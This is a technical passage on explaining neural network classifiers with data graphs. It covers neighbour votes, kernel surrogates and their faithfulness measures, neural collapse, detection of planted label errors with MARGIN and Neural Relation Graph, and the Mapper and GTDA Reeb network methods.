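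Even for a single network, the result can depend on when training stops. Bolević and colleagues gave NNK 50 candidate neighbours on NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds. NNK beat the trained classifier at the checkpoint with the best validation results, but generally did worse at the last checkpoint. They attribute the reversal to the quality and stability of the embedding. An analyst should therefore measure agreement on the exact version of the network being explained, and measure it again after any further training.

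### Equal accuracy and equal answers

Suppose a network and two neighbour votes classify ten photographs, five of cats and five of dogs. The table gives the probability that each classifier assigns to "cat", and a value above 0.5 means the output is "cat".

| Photograph | True class | Network | Vote A | Vote B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 2 | cat | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
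| 3 | cat | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | cat | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 5 | cat | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 6 | dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 7 | dog | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 8 | dog | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 9 | dog | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 10 | dog | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

All three are 80% accurate. The network gets photographs 5 and 6 wrong, while vote A gets 1 and 10 wrong, so they give different answers on four of the ten. A researcher who compared only their accuracies would miss this disagreement. Vote A is right about photographs 5 and 6, so its neighbours could not explain either of the network's mistakes.

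Vote B gives the same answer as the network every time, including both mistakes, but its probabilities differ from the network's by 0.29 on average. The network is almost certain about photograph 1 and unsure about photograph 6, while vote B is nearly undecided about photograph 1 and almost certain about photograph 6. Someone who used vote B to find the network's doubtful decisions would look at the wrong photographs.

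The same reasoning applies to the Wide-ResNet result. If the original network's accuracy was also 97.3%, each method got 270 of the 10,000 test photographs wrong. They could have made exactly the same mistakes, or disagreed on as many as 540 photographs.

Counting matching answers avoids this problem, as long as the neighbours alone make the prediction. *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* also reports that predictions stayed the same for 98.8% to 99.3% of images on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But in that test the network's own output had 88% of the weight and the neighbours had 12%, so high agreement was almost inevitable. Yadav and Chaudhuri's figure of 88.1% for the single nearest neighbour on CIFAR-10 is lower but is better evidence, because the network's output played no part in the vote.

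### Comparing probabilities

The most careful comparison of outputs comes from research on kernel surrogates, which predict from similarities to the whole training set instead of a few neighbours. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, computed the similarity $\kappa(x,x_i)$ between an input and each of the $N$ training examples, then gave class $c$ the score

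$$s_c(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x,x_i)+b_c .$$

They learned the weights $W_{c,i}$ and the constants $b_c$ from the same labelled data as the network, and converted the scores into probabilities in the usual way. Each training example contributes $W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x,x_i)+b_c/N$ to the score, and these contributions add up exactly to $s_c(x)$. They did not use the network's outputs to learn the weights, so any agreement between the surrogate and the network has to come from the shared labels and from a similarity measure that reflects how the network works.

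Their preferred measure, the trace neural tangent kernel, uses gradients. Let $g^c(x)$ be the list of numbers that describes how the network's score for class $c$ would change with a small change in each parameter. The kernel is

$$\kappa(x_i,x_j)=\frac{\sum_c g^c(x_i)\cdot g^c(x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_c\lVert g^c(x_i)\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c\lVert g^c(x_j)\rVert^2}} .$$

Two photographs are similar under this measure if the same adjustments to the parameters would shift their scores in the same way. The measure uses every layer, whereas DeepNNK uses only the embedding just before the last layer.

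To compare the outputs, Engel and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of inputs and checks whether the surrogate and the network put them in the same order of probability. With $P$ pairs in the same order and $Q$ in the opposite order,

$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}.$$

The value of $\tau$ is 1 if the orders match completely and $-1$ if they are reversed. Vote B in the table gives the same answers as the network, but its $\tau$ is only 5/45, or 0.11. It agrees with the network on the order of all 25 pairs that combine a predicted cat with a predicted dog, but reverses the other 20 pairs, where both members have the same predicted class.

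Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the gradient kernel's $\tau$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. Engel and colleagues regard these values as high faithfulness, although a $\tau$ of 0.70 means that the surrogate and the network order 15% of pairs differently.

They also compared several kernels on one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how often the surrogate and the network chose the same wrong class, as a share of all the photographs that at least one of them got wrong.

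| Source of similarity | Accuracy minus the network's (points) | $\tau$ | Same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients for each class | −0.30 | 0.776 | 0.75 |
| Gradients summed over classes, then compressed | −0.30 | 0.407 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings from several layers | −0.32 | 0.768 | 0.80 |
| Last embedding only | −0.20 | 0.630 | 0.73 |

The two gradient kernels have the same accuracy gap, but one follows the network's probabilities far more closely. That kernel took 389 hours to compute and the other took 7.4 minutes, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have had good reason to choose the faster one. A compressed version of the slower kernel took about an hour and still reached a $\tau$ of 0.737.

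Even these more careful measures can conflict. Engel and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT, a language model, on the task of judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. The gradient kernel had a much higher $\tau$ than the last-embedding kernel (0.81 against 0.52), but the last-embedding kernel shared far more of the network's mistakes (0.91 against 0.67). They acknowledge that the second measure makes it harder to say which kernel is best. The choice depends on whether the explanation is meant to account for the network's confidence or its errors.

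Rank correlation also misses some errors. A surrogate that moved every probability halfway towards 0.5 would have a $\tau$ of 1, even though it would turn 0.98 into 0.74. Engel and colleagues address this by fitting a curve that maps the surrogate's values onto the network's. They compute $\tau$ only for the probability of the true class, so when the network is wrong, $\tau$ doesn't reflect how the network divided the remaining probability among the other classes.

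Agreement on ordinary test data also doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. In another experiment, Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as one target class. On ordinary test images, the surrogate built from the last embedding was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the network. On test images with the square, the difference was 81 points. The gradient surrogate stayed within half a point of the network's accuracy on both sets.

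Matching a network's outputs also can't determine which training examples deserve credit for a prediction, since a sum over 50,000 examples and a vote among ten can both come close to those outputs. Engel and colleagues, who used the sum, found no case in which a small number of examples dominated a prediction. Even the largest contributions were small beside the combined effect of all the others, and they warn that showing only the top few could mislead people. Dong and colleagues matched the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on the same dataset with a vote among ten equally weighted photographs. Engel and colleagues say that nothing guarantees that their surrogate reaches its predictions in the same way as the network.

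### Neural collapse

Some agreement between votes and networks follows from how training arranges the embeddings. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies almost all its training images correctly. They trained three types of network on seven image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found that in the last embedding, images of the same class moved closer and closer to their average, a pattern they named neural collapse.

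Let $h_{i,c}$ be the last embedding of training image $i$ from class $c$, and let $\mu_c$ be the average for that class. The variation within classes is

$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname*{average}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^{\top},$$

and it shrinks towards zero relative to the variation between classes. The class averages also become equally distant from one another, and the weights of the last layer line up with them. As a result, the network's decision approaches a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest average:

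$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h+b_c)\;\longrightarrow\;\arg\min_c\,\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert .$$

Here $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the last layer's weights and constant for class $c$. Papyan and colleagues checked the rule on test images, and the share of images on which the rule and the network disagreed fell towards zero during training.

A vote among neighbours then agrees with the network almost automatically. Suppose the collapse is complete, so all 5,000 training cats have the same embedding. If a test photograph lies closer to that point than to any other class average, the network outputs "cat". Its five nearest neighbours by straight-line distance are all cats, so the vote gives the same answer. This would happen whatever features the network had used to bring the cats together.

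The choice of neighbours, however, would be arbitrary. All 5,000 cats would be at the same distance from the test photograph, so any of the about 26 quadrillion possible sets of five would be equally correct. NNK would not help, since it cannot choose between exact duplicates either. The five cats shown to a user might have ears like those in the test photograph, but the order of the files or rounding errors would have determined the selection.

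Complete collapse would also remove the information in the vote's probabilities, so they would no longer show how uncertain the network was. If a photograph lay only slightly closer to the cats than to the dogs, the network might give "cat" a probability of 0.55. The five nearest neighbours would still all be cats, so the vote would also answer "cat", but with a probability of 1.

Real networks stop short of this extreme. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) reports that the deepest embeddings usually vary less within a class than those from intermediate layers, but do not collapse exactly. The remaining differences could still reflect something real about the photographs, so "nearly arbitrary" fairly describes only networks close to the limit. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, formally defines the properties in the basic account, and *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via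 Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) still uses them as its starting point.

Longer training does not always make a vote match a network. Bolević and colleagues found that the two generally differed in accuracy at the last snapshot.

There is some visual evidence that neighbours become less meaningful at the last layer. Engel and colleagues displayed the five most similar training images under each kernel, and those from the gradient kernel had more in common with the test image than those from the last embedding. They suggest neural collapse as the reason. In Dong and colleagues' work, the neighbours found at the deepest layers likewise included some vehicles that looked little like the test car. Both groups based these observations on their own inspection of a few images.

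Choosing an earlier layer preserves more of the differences between images of the same class, but it can reduce the graph's agreement with the network, as it did at the first layer of Yadav and Chaudhuri's CIFAR-10 network. Similarity in earlier layers may also depend on irrelevant details. Engel and colleagues noticed that their kernel from several layers was sensitive to background pixels, though they thought their choice of layers might be responsible.

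An analyst can check for this problem by looking further down the list of neighbours. If the fifth-nearest cat has a cosine of 0.990 with the test photograph and the five-hundredth has 0.989, the vote may still match the network's prediction, but there is little reason to show a user the five nearest cats in particular.

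## Finding planted label errors with signals on the graph

One drawback of comparing a neighbour vote with a network's outputs is that nobody has a list of the training examples that a correct explanation should pick out. Researchers can make such a list by planting errors in the training labels, then count how many of the mislabelled examples a method finds. In *MARGIN* (Model Analysis and Reasoning using Graph-based Interpretability), Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017) ran this test on a method that looks for examples whose labels clash with their surroundings in a data graph.

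### Signals, filters and smoothness

A graph signal assigns a number to every node of a graph. If the nodes are photographs, the number might be 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else. The signal has a low frequency where linked nodes have similar values and a high frequency where their values differ sharply. These terms come from the analysis of sound and other signals over time, where the graph is a chain of successive moments.

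A filter removes some frequencies and keeps others. The simplest low-pass filter replaces each node's value with the average over its neighbours, which evens out sudden jumps. Subtracting this average from the original value gives a high-pass filter, which removes whatever a node shares with its neighbours and leaves the sharp local changes.

A related quantity, smoothness, describes the whole signal with one number. With the adjacency matrix $A$ and degree matrix $D$ of the data graph, the smoothness of a signal $s$ is

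$$\sigma(s)=s^{\top}(D-A)\,s=\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(s_i-s_j)^2 .$$

Confusingly, a smooth signal has a low value of $\sigma$. For the cat signal, $\sigma$ is the total weight of the edges between cat photographs and other photographs. The label smoothness is the sum of $\sigma$ over all classes, divided by a constant. It is zero only if no edge joins two different classes.

Label smoothness can help monitor training. *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods* (Lassance, Bontonou and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments that measured it at each layer of a network. The last few layers had similar values in well-trained networks, but widely different values in other networks. The values also kept changing after training accuracy had levelled off near 100%, so the embeddings were still changing.

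However, Lassance and colleagues point out that very different signals can have the same smoothness. If every edge has a weight of 1, one mislabelled cat connected to five correctly labelled cats adds 5 to the total for the cat signal. Five edges between correctly labelled cats and dogs add the same amount. Finding the mislabelled cat requires a separate score for each node.

### How MARGIN scores a label

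An analyst who uses MARGIN first chooses the nodes. These are all the examples in the dataset when the goal is to find wrong labels, but they can be pieces of a single photograph when the goal is to explain that photograph. The analyst then links each node to its $k$ nearest neighbours, using either the raw data or a network's embeddings.

The next step is to define a signal on the graph. For wrong labels, Anirudh and colleagues use the share of a node's neighbours that have a different label:

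$$f(i)=1-\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}L(i,j).$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, and $L(i,j)$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The last step applies the high-pass filter and squares the result:

$$I(i)=\Big(f(i)-\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}f(j)\Big)^2 .$$

Anirudh and colleagues call $I(i)$ an influence score, but it does not measure training influence, because its formula contains no prediction and computing it involves no retraining.

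Suppose six photographs of cats are all linked to one another, and one is labelled "dog". All five of its neighbours have a different label, so its $f$ is 1. Each of the other photographs has one neighbour out of five with a different label, so its $f$ is 0.2. The score of the mislabelled photograph is $(1-0.2)^2$, or 0.64. For each of the others, the average $f$ over its neighbours is $(1+4\times0.2)/5=0.36$, so its score is $(0.2-0.36)^2$, or about 0.026, which is much lower than the mislabelled photograph's score.

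It stands out much less when there are more wrong labels in the group:

| Wrong labels among the six | $f$ if wrong | $f$ if correct | Score if wrong | Score if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.10 |

With three wrong labels, every photograph has an $f$ of 0.6, so the filter subtracts 0.6 from 0.6 and every score is zero. The scores are also zero if all the labels are correct and the six photographs show three cats and three dogs at the border between the classes. With four wrong labels, the two correctly labeled photographs look like the errors. If all six labels are wrong, every $f$ is zero and so is every score.

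The zeros in the three-three case come from filtering twice. With two classes coded as 0 and 1, $f$ is already the result of a high-pass filter on the labels $y$, without the sign:

$$f(i)=\Big|\,y_i-\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}y_j\Big| .$$

MARGIN filters this result again, which removes any disagreement that a whole neighbourhood shares. An analyst who ranked the photographs by $f$ alone would still see 0.6 for all six. Anirudh and colleagues prefer to filter $f$ because they expect $f$ to vary more smoothly than the labels, which should make sharp changes easier to detect. But they did not compare MARGIN with a ranking by $f$, so we can't tell from their results whether the second filter helps.

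The formula is also a better basis for reproducing the method than the paper's short Python program, which averages $f$ over the neighbours before filtering it, divides by the number of neighbours twice and takes absolute values instead of squares. In a hand calculation on the six photographs with one wrong label, the program gives the mislabelled photograph the lowest score, 0.43 against 1 for each of the others. The published results may well come from different code.

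### Planted errors in emails and photographs

Anirudh and colleagues first tested MARGIN on 4,138 emails from the Enron spam dataset, about 30% of them spam. They flipped 10% of the labels at random and described each email by how often it used the 500 most common words. They linked each email to its 20 nearest neighbours, then simulated a reviewer who checks the emails in order of score and corrects the wrong labels.

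After checking 30% of the emails, the reviewer had found nearly 95% of the flipped labels, on average over ten repetitions. This was about ten percentage points more than with influence functions. The reviewer would have read about 1,240 emails and found roughly 390 of the 414 errors. A reviewer who read the same number at random would have found about 124.

The Enron graph uses word counts and no network, so the result shows only that emails with similar words usually have the same label. In a 2021 journal version, Anirudh and colleagues added a test on 3,000 photographs of cats and dogs, where MARGIN's lead over influence functions was even larger. They took the embeddings from the second-to-last layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and do not mention training it on the flipped labels, so the planted errors probably did not affect the embeddings. A network that someone wants to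 explain has usually been trained on the wrong labels, and it may have moved the mislabelled photographs towards the wrong class.

Random flips also suit this method well. In an area where all emails belong to one class, flipping 10% of the labels gives a flipped email an $f$ of about 0.9 and a correct one about 0.1. The average is about 0.18, so the typical score is 0.52 for a flipped email and 0.006 for a correct one. At a border where half of the neighbours are from each class, every email has an $f$ of about 0.5, and the scores depend mostly on chance.

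The 2017 results fit this pattern, since the flipped emails with the highest scores were far from the border between the classes. Anirudh and colleagues consider this an advantage because correcting such emails should improve a model the most. However, their experiment measured how many errors the reviewer found and did not test how much the model improved.

Planted errors are a good test of whether a method can find isolated disagreements between labels and similarity, because the researcher knows every correct answer, but they give no evidence of why a network made a decision. The researcher flips the labels before anyone trains a network, so the list of flipped labels would be the same for two networks that learned from them in completely different ways. A method could find every email with a flipped label without identifying which emails affected a particular prediction.

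### Cats and dogs that confuse AlexNet

Anirudh and colleagues come closer to explaining a network in a study of two ImageNet classes, tabby cats and Great Danes. They built the graph from AlexNet's second-to-last layer with $k = 30$ and used the same signal $f$, but planted no errors. The highest-scoring photographs were meant to be the ones that confuse the network most. In many of them, the animal's face was not visible or was turned away from the camera. The researchers repeated the study on handwritten digits with another network, and the highest-scoring zeros and sixes had unusual shapes.

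They describe the confusing photographs as the closest to the network's decision boundary. This is hard to reconcile with the email results, where the same score was highest far from the border between the classes. A possible explanation, based on the six-photograph example, is that a cat gets a high score when nearly all its neighbours are dogs, which places it on the wrong side of the border rather than close to it. Photographs right at the border, with an even mix of neighbours, would get low scores.

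A cat photograph surrounded by dog photographs in the graph is still a good candidate for a wrong prediction, because neighbours and networks often agree. But $f$ is based on human labels, not AlexNet's outputs, and Anirudh and colleagues do not report how many of the high-scoring photographs AlexNet misclassified.

The observation about faces has the same weakness as the earlier one about triangular ears among a cat's neighbours, because hidden faces may be just as common in the low-scoring photographs. Testing whether AlexNet uses the face would require covering it in a correctly classified photograph and checking whether the output changes.

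### Errors that occur in groups

People who label data tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone sorting photographs into cats and dogs who labels every poodle a cat. A network may place the poodles together, so a poodle's nearest neighbours are other poodles with the same wrong label. The poodle's $f$ is then zero, which gives MARGIN no basis for flagging it.

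Drory and colleagues studied how accurate classifiers are after training on wrong labels, but did not try to find the errors. They used the embeddings of a network trained on correct labels to divide each class into clusters. In one cluster per class, they changed every label to the same wrong class. With 20% of the MNIST labels wrong, a network trained on these concentrated errors was about 80% accurate, compared with close to 100% when the errors were spread at random.

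They attribute the difference to which label is most common in each neighbourhood. If a share $\gamma$ of the labels in ten classes is replaced at random, a training example has its correct label with probability $1-\gamma+\gamma/10$. At $\gamma=0.8$ this is 0.28, against 0.08 for each wrong label, so the correct label still tends to win a vote among many neighbours. If every error in a class goes to the same wrong class, the correct label is no longer the most common once half of the labels are wrong. When the errors fill a whole area, the vote there is wrong even if the dataset has few errors overall.

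In these experiments the networks behaved much like the neighbour vote, so the same label errors can cause a network to make wrong predictions and also go undetected by a neighbour-based check of its training data. A user who sees a poodle classified as "cat", with five similar images labelled "cat" as the explanation, would get a fairly accurate account of what the network learned but no warning that the labels are wrong. The graph explains the decision well here but fails to reveal the label errors, which shows that these are separate tasks.

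### Plausible and real label errors

Tests with more realistic errors also favour graphs, but by smaller margins. Kim, Yun and Song (2023), in *Neural Relation Graph*, link every example to every other and let each edge count as a conflict or an agreement. The strength of an edge is

$$K_{ij}=\big|\max(0,\cos(z_i,z_j))\;p_i\cdot p_j\big|^{t},$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $p_i$ is the network's list of class probabilities for it, and $t$ is a power that weakens the less similar pairs. The edge weight $w_{ij}$ is $K_{ij}$ if the two labels differ and $-K_{ij}$ if they match.

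Adding up a node's edge weights gives a first score, but a correct example with several mislabelled neighbours can get a high total too. Kim and colleagues therefore keep a set $S$ of suspected errors and reverse the evidence that comes from it:

$$s_i=\sum_{j\notin S}w_{ij}-\sum_{j\in S}w_{ij}.$$

They start with $S$ empty, move every example above a threshold into $S$, recalculate the scores and repeat until nothing changes.

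If two of the six linked cats have wrong labels and every $K_{ij}$ is 1, each wrong label starts with four conflicts and one agreement, for a score of 3. Each correct label starts with two conflicts and three agreements, for a score of $-1$. A threshold of zero puts the two wrong labels into $S$. Their agreement with each other then counts against them, and the scores become 5 for the wrong labels and $-5$ for the correct ones. MARGIN's score for a wrong label, by contrast, falls from 0.64 to 0.10 when a second error appears. If three labels are wrong and three are correct, every photograph starts with a score of 1, and no method could tell which three are wrong from these labels and similarities alone.

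In their main test, Kim and colleagues changed 8% of the training labels in ImageNet to a trained network's second-ranked class, to make the errors plausible. They then trained a different, large network on the altered labels and ranked the images by their scores. They measured average precision, which is 1 if all the errors come first and about 0.08 for a random order. The graph reached 0.526, and the best of six other methods reached 0.484. To catch 95% of the errors, a reviewer would have to check roughly 36% of the images using the graph and 52% using the best alternative.

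Much of this result comes from the network's predictions. When Kim and colleagues removed the factor $p_i\cdot p_j$ and used only the embeddings, average precision fell to 0.471, slightly below the best alternative. Catching 95% of the errors still took far fewer checks with this graph, so similarity between embeddings also helps, mainly with the errors that are harder to find.

They also tested whether the method could find real errors, using the roughly 29% of labels in ImageNet's validation set that experts had revised, often by allowing several labels for one image. Across four networks, average precision with the graph was between 0.733 and 0.744, which was 0.018 to 0.025 above the best alternative on each network. This is better evidence than tests on randomly flipped labels because nobody designed the errors to suit the method, though the method's advantage is small.

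Training for longer made the errors harder to find. With 8% planted errors, average precision began to fall after 30 of the 50 passes through the data. Kim and colleagues suspect that the network was memorising the wrong labels. Averaging the scores from four stages of training raised the graph's average precision to 0.562, but it also raised that of a much simpler method to 0.544. The simpler method uses no graph and measures only how strongly the network favours other classes over the given label.

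In their review of graph signal processing, Dong and colleagues describe the amount of computation MARGIN needs on large datasets as a clear disadvantage. This problem now looks less serious for label checking in general. Kim and colleagues scored 1.2 million images in about seven minutes on one graphics processor, after spending nearly two hours computing the embeddings and predictions. Their method also still outperformed the methods it was compared with when it used only a random 1% of the images.

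Work from 2026 still assumes that similar examples should have the same label. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) combines a nearest-neighbour check with a comparison across the whole dataset, and still describes the areas near class boundaries as difficult. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) uses no graph. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of a network trained on the faulty labels, looks for outliers, and reports finding more of the errors than earlier methods.

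The clearest recent sign that graph methods have trouble with systematic label errors comes from object detection, where the labels are boxes around objects in a photograph. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) describes a method that smooths the existing labels over a graph of detected objects to find missing or badly placed boxes. It ranked the errors better than the object detector alone on the COCO and Cityscapes datasets, but worse on KITTI and Pascal VOC. The graph method did worst on KITTI, where the original labels differ a lot from the corrected ones, because smoothing spreads the bias of the original labels to neighboring objects in the graph.

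## Dividing the data into regions with Mapper and Reeb networks

Mapper, an algorithm from topology (the mathematics of shape), summarises a whole dataset as a small graph. Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022) adapted it to the outputs of neural networks in *Topological structure of complex predictions*. Their method, graph-based topological data analysis (GTDA), builds a Reeb network whose nodes are small groups of inputs. The Reeb network gives an overview of where the neural network's predictions change and which groups of inputs lie on each side. A ranking of suspicious labels or a set of nearest neighbours doesn't give this overview, because it deals with one input at a time. An analyst can use a connected part of the Reeb network as the region that explains a decision.

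### Mapper in four steps

Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson (2007), in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets*, introduced Mapper as a way to extract simple descriptions of complicated data. It has four steps:

1. Choose a lens, which is a function that gives every data point a number.
2. Cut the range of the lens into overlapping slices of equal width.
3. Cluster the points in each slice separately, using any clustering algorithm.
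4. Draw each cluster as a node, and link two nodes if their clusters share a point.

Suppose the data are photographs of cats and dogs, the lens is a network's probability for "cat", and the slices run from 0 to 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.6 to 1. In the top slice, the clustering algorithm separates tabby cats from white cats. One blurred tabby has a probability of 0.65, so it also falls in the middle slice, and Mapper links its cluster there to the tabby cluster. If every white cat has a probability above 0.7, the white cats form a node with no links. The graph then connects the tabbies, but not the white cats, to photographs that the network is unsure about. If the slices didn't overlap, they would share no photographs and the graph would have no links.

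Mapper approximates a Reeb graph, which is defined for continuous shapes. For a shape $X$ and a lens $f$, the Reeb graph merges two points $x$ and $y$ if $f(x)=f(y)$ and both lie in the same connected part of the set where $f$ has that value. *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (2025) illustrates this with the surface of a doughnut and height as the lens. If the doughnut stands on its edge, a horizontal cut near the bottom gives one closed curve, a cut through the hole gives two, and a cut near the top gives one again. Shrinking every curve to a point leaves a line that splits in two and rejoins, so the graph preserves the hole. With several lenses, the same rule gives a Reeb space, which can have more than one dimension. A Reeb network is a graph that approximates a Reeb space.

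The standard Mapper algorithm does not use labels, as *MAPLE* (2026) points out. A network's decisions influence the result only if the analyst uses the network's outputs as the lens or its embeddings for the clustering.

### The trouble with one lens per class

*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, a survey by Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), reports that most applications of Mapper use one or two lenses. A classifier with ten classes gives ten probabilities for each input, so the obvious extension is to use each probability as a lens. Mapper then divides the range of every lens into slices and clusters the inputs that fall in the same combination of slices.

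With ten slices per lens, there are $10^{10}$ combinations. Most are impossible because the ten probabilities must add up to one, but about 92,000 remain even without counting the overlaps. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 photographs, so most combinations would contain few or none. Others could contain thousands, for example if the network gives nearly every cat a probability above 0.9 of being a cat.

Liu and colleagues ran into both problems. Most of the networks in their trials had too many tiny pieces or single points to be informative. When they applied Mapper to a small dataset with three classes, it put most of one class into a few nodes because the probabilities for that class were very unevenly distributed. They considered compressing the probabilities into fewer lenses, but then a lens would no longer stand for a class. Versions of Mapper that adapt the slices to the density of the data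 did not help, and Liu and colleagues do not establish why.

*Topological Interpretability for Deep-Learning* (Spannaus, Hanson and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by using only two lenses, however many classes there are. It applies Mapper to networks that classify text, such as cancer pathology reports. The lenses are each document's true class and the probability that the network assigned to that class. However, they do not record which wrong class had the highest probability. If a network confidently classifies one cat as a dog and another as a horse, both cats have a low probability for "cat", so only their embeddings can separate them. The method also needs the true class of every input, whereas GTDA can include unlabelled inputs.

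### Building a Reeb network with GTDA

GTDA starts from a data graph and a table $P$ of predictions, with a row for each input and a column for each class. It uses every column as a lens. Liu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a Swiss roll, here 1,000 points scattered along a spiral, with successive thirds of the spiral as the three classes. They linked each point to its five nearest neighbours and trained a small graph neural network on 10% of the labels, with another 10% for validation. They then added edges to the graph linking each point to the two others with the most similar embeddings. Unlike the image classifiers in the earlier examples, this network takes the original graph as input, so the graph is part of the computation as well as the explanation.

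**Smoothing.** GTDA first evens out the predictions over the data graph. With the adjacency matrix $A$ and degree matrix $D$, it repeats

$$P^{(i+1)}=(1-\alpha)P+\alpha D^{-1}AP^{(i)},\qquad P^{(0)}=P.$$

Here $D^{-1}A$ is the simple low-pass filter that averages over each input's neighbours. Liu and colleagues always set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so each step adds half of the original prediction to half of the neighbours' latest average. Suppose six photographs all have edges to one another, and the network gives one of them a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and the other five 0.1. After one step, the first photograph has 0.5 and the others have 0.18. After five steps the values are about 0.54 and 0.17, and further steps hardly change them, because the original predictions enter the formula at every step.

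GTDA then rescales each column so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Even a class that the network never predicts with much confidence therefore starts with the same range as every other class.

GTDA next splits each connected component of the data graph along the lens with the widest range of values in that component. Suppose that in one component the smoothed values run from 0.1 to 0.9 for "cat", from 0.2 to 0.8 for "dog" and from 0 to 0.3 for "horse". GTDA picks "cat" and cuts its range at 0.5. To create an overlap, it extends the lower half by a fraction $r$ of its length. If $r$ is 0.1, the lower half lengthens from 0.4 to 0.44 and ends at 0.54, so a photograph at 0.52 belongs to both halves.

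The connected components within each half become the new groups, so GTDA needs no separate clustering algorithm. It keeps splitting each group on the lens with the widest range within that group, until the group has at most $K$ points or no lens varies by more than $d$.

This procedure never creates an empty slice, because one half always contains the lowest value and the other the highest. For the same reason, every new group is smaller than the one it came from, so the splitting eventually ends. The slices become narrower where points are crowded together, while Mapper's slices have a fixed width. Splitting on one lens at a time makes very large problems feasible. Liu and colleagues processed 1.3 million images with 2,000 lenses in a little over seven hours.

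On the Swiss roll, GTDA first split the data on the lens for class 1, which separated an inner part of the spiral from an outer part. It then split the inner part on the lens for class 3 and the outer part on the lens for class 2, which produced seven groups. It kept splitting until no group had more than 20 points, and ended with 247 groups.

**Merging and linking.** Many of those 247 groups were tiny, and some were single points, so splitting alone had not solved the problem that made Mapper's output hard to use. GTDA repairs this afterwards. For each group with $s_1$ points or fewer, it looks at all the edges of the data graph that lead out of the group and measures how different the predictions at the two ends are:

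$$f(i,j)=\max_c\big|P^{(S)}_{ic}-P^{(S)}_{jc}\big| .$$

Here $S$ is the number of smoothing steps, and the values are the stretched ones. If two points have values of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), the difference is 0.3. GTDA picks the edge with the smallest difference, merges the small group with the group at the other end, and repeats this until every group is large enough.

Each group then becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their groups share a point, as in Mapper. This can still leave small pieces of the network disconnected from the rest. For each piece with $s_2$ nodes or fewer, GTDA finds the outgoing edge of the data graph with the smallest difference and adds a link between the nodes at its two ends. Liu and colleagues argue that slightly wider slices would have included these links anyway.

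The comparison of GTDA with Mapper on the Swiss roll is uneven, because the original Mapper has no merging or linking steps. It shows that GTDA as a whole gives a more readable result, but doesn't separate the effect of the new way of splitting from that of merging and linking.

The method has eight parameters:

| Parameter | What it sets | Suggested value | Swiss roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | Group size at which splitting stops | 5% of the smallest class | 20 |
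| $d$ | Range of the lenses at which splitting stops | 0 or 0.001 | 0 |
| $r$ | Overlap between the two halves | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| $s_1$ | Largest group that GTDA merges into another | 5 | 5 |
| $s_2$ | Largest piece, in nodes, that gets an extra link | 5 | 5 |
| $\alpha$ | Weight of the neighbours in smoothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $S$ | Number of smoothing steps | 5 or 10 | 5 |
| $f$ | Measure of difference for merging and linking | Largest difference in any class | Same |

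Liu and colleagues consider $K$ and $r$ the most important parameters and set them by looking at the map. They start with large values and reduce them if a piece is too big to draw or clearly mixes classes. This is practical, but analysts also hope to find mixed classes, so reducing the values until the mixing disappears could remove some of the evidence.

They describe automatic selection as an open question. *MAPLE* offers a data-driven way to choose Mapper's slices, but it uses Mapper to predict labels directly, not to explain a trained network. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (Sen, Singh and Tiwari, 2026) describes the output of Mapper and its variants as highly sensitive to these choices.

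### How the map differs from the network's predictions

In the finished map, each node is a small pie chart. Its size shows how many inputs the group contains, and its slices show how many the network assigned to each class. GTDA changes the network's predictions before it forms the groups, and then changes the groups. The map is therefore less direct than David Gleich, one of the method's developers, suggested in Purdue University's *The mind’s eye of a neural network system*, where he said that if a network could speak, the tool would show "what it would be trying to say".

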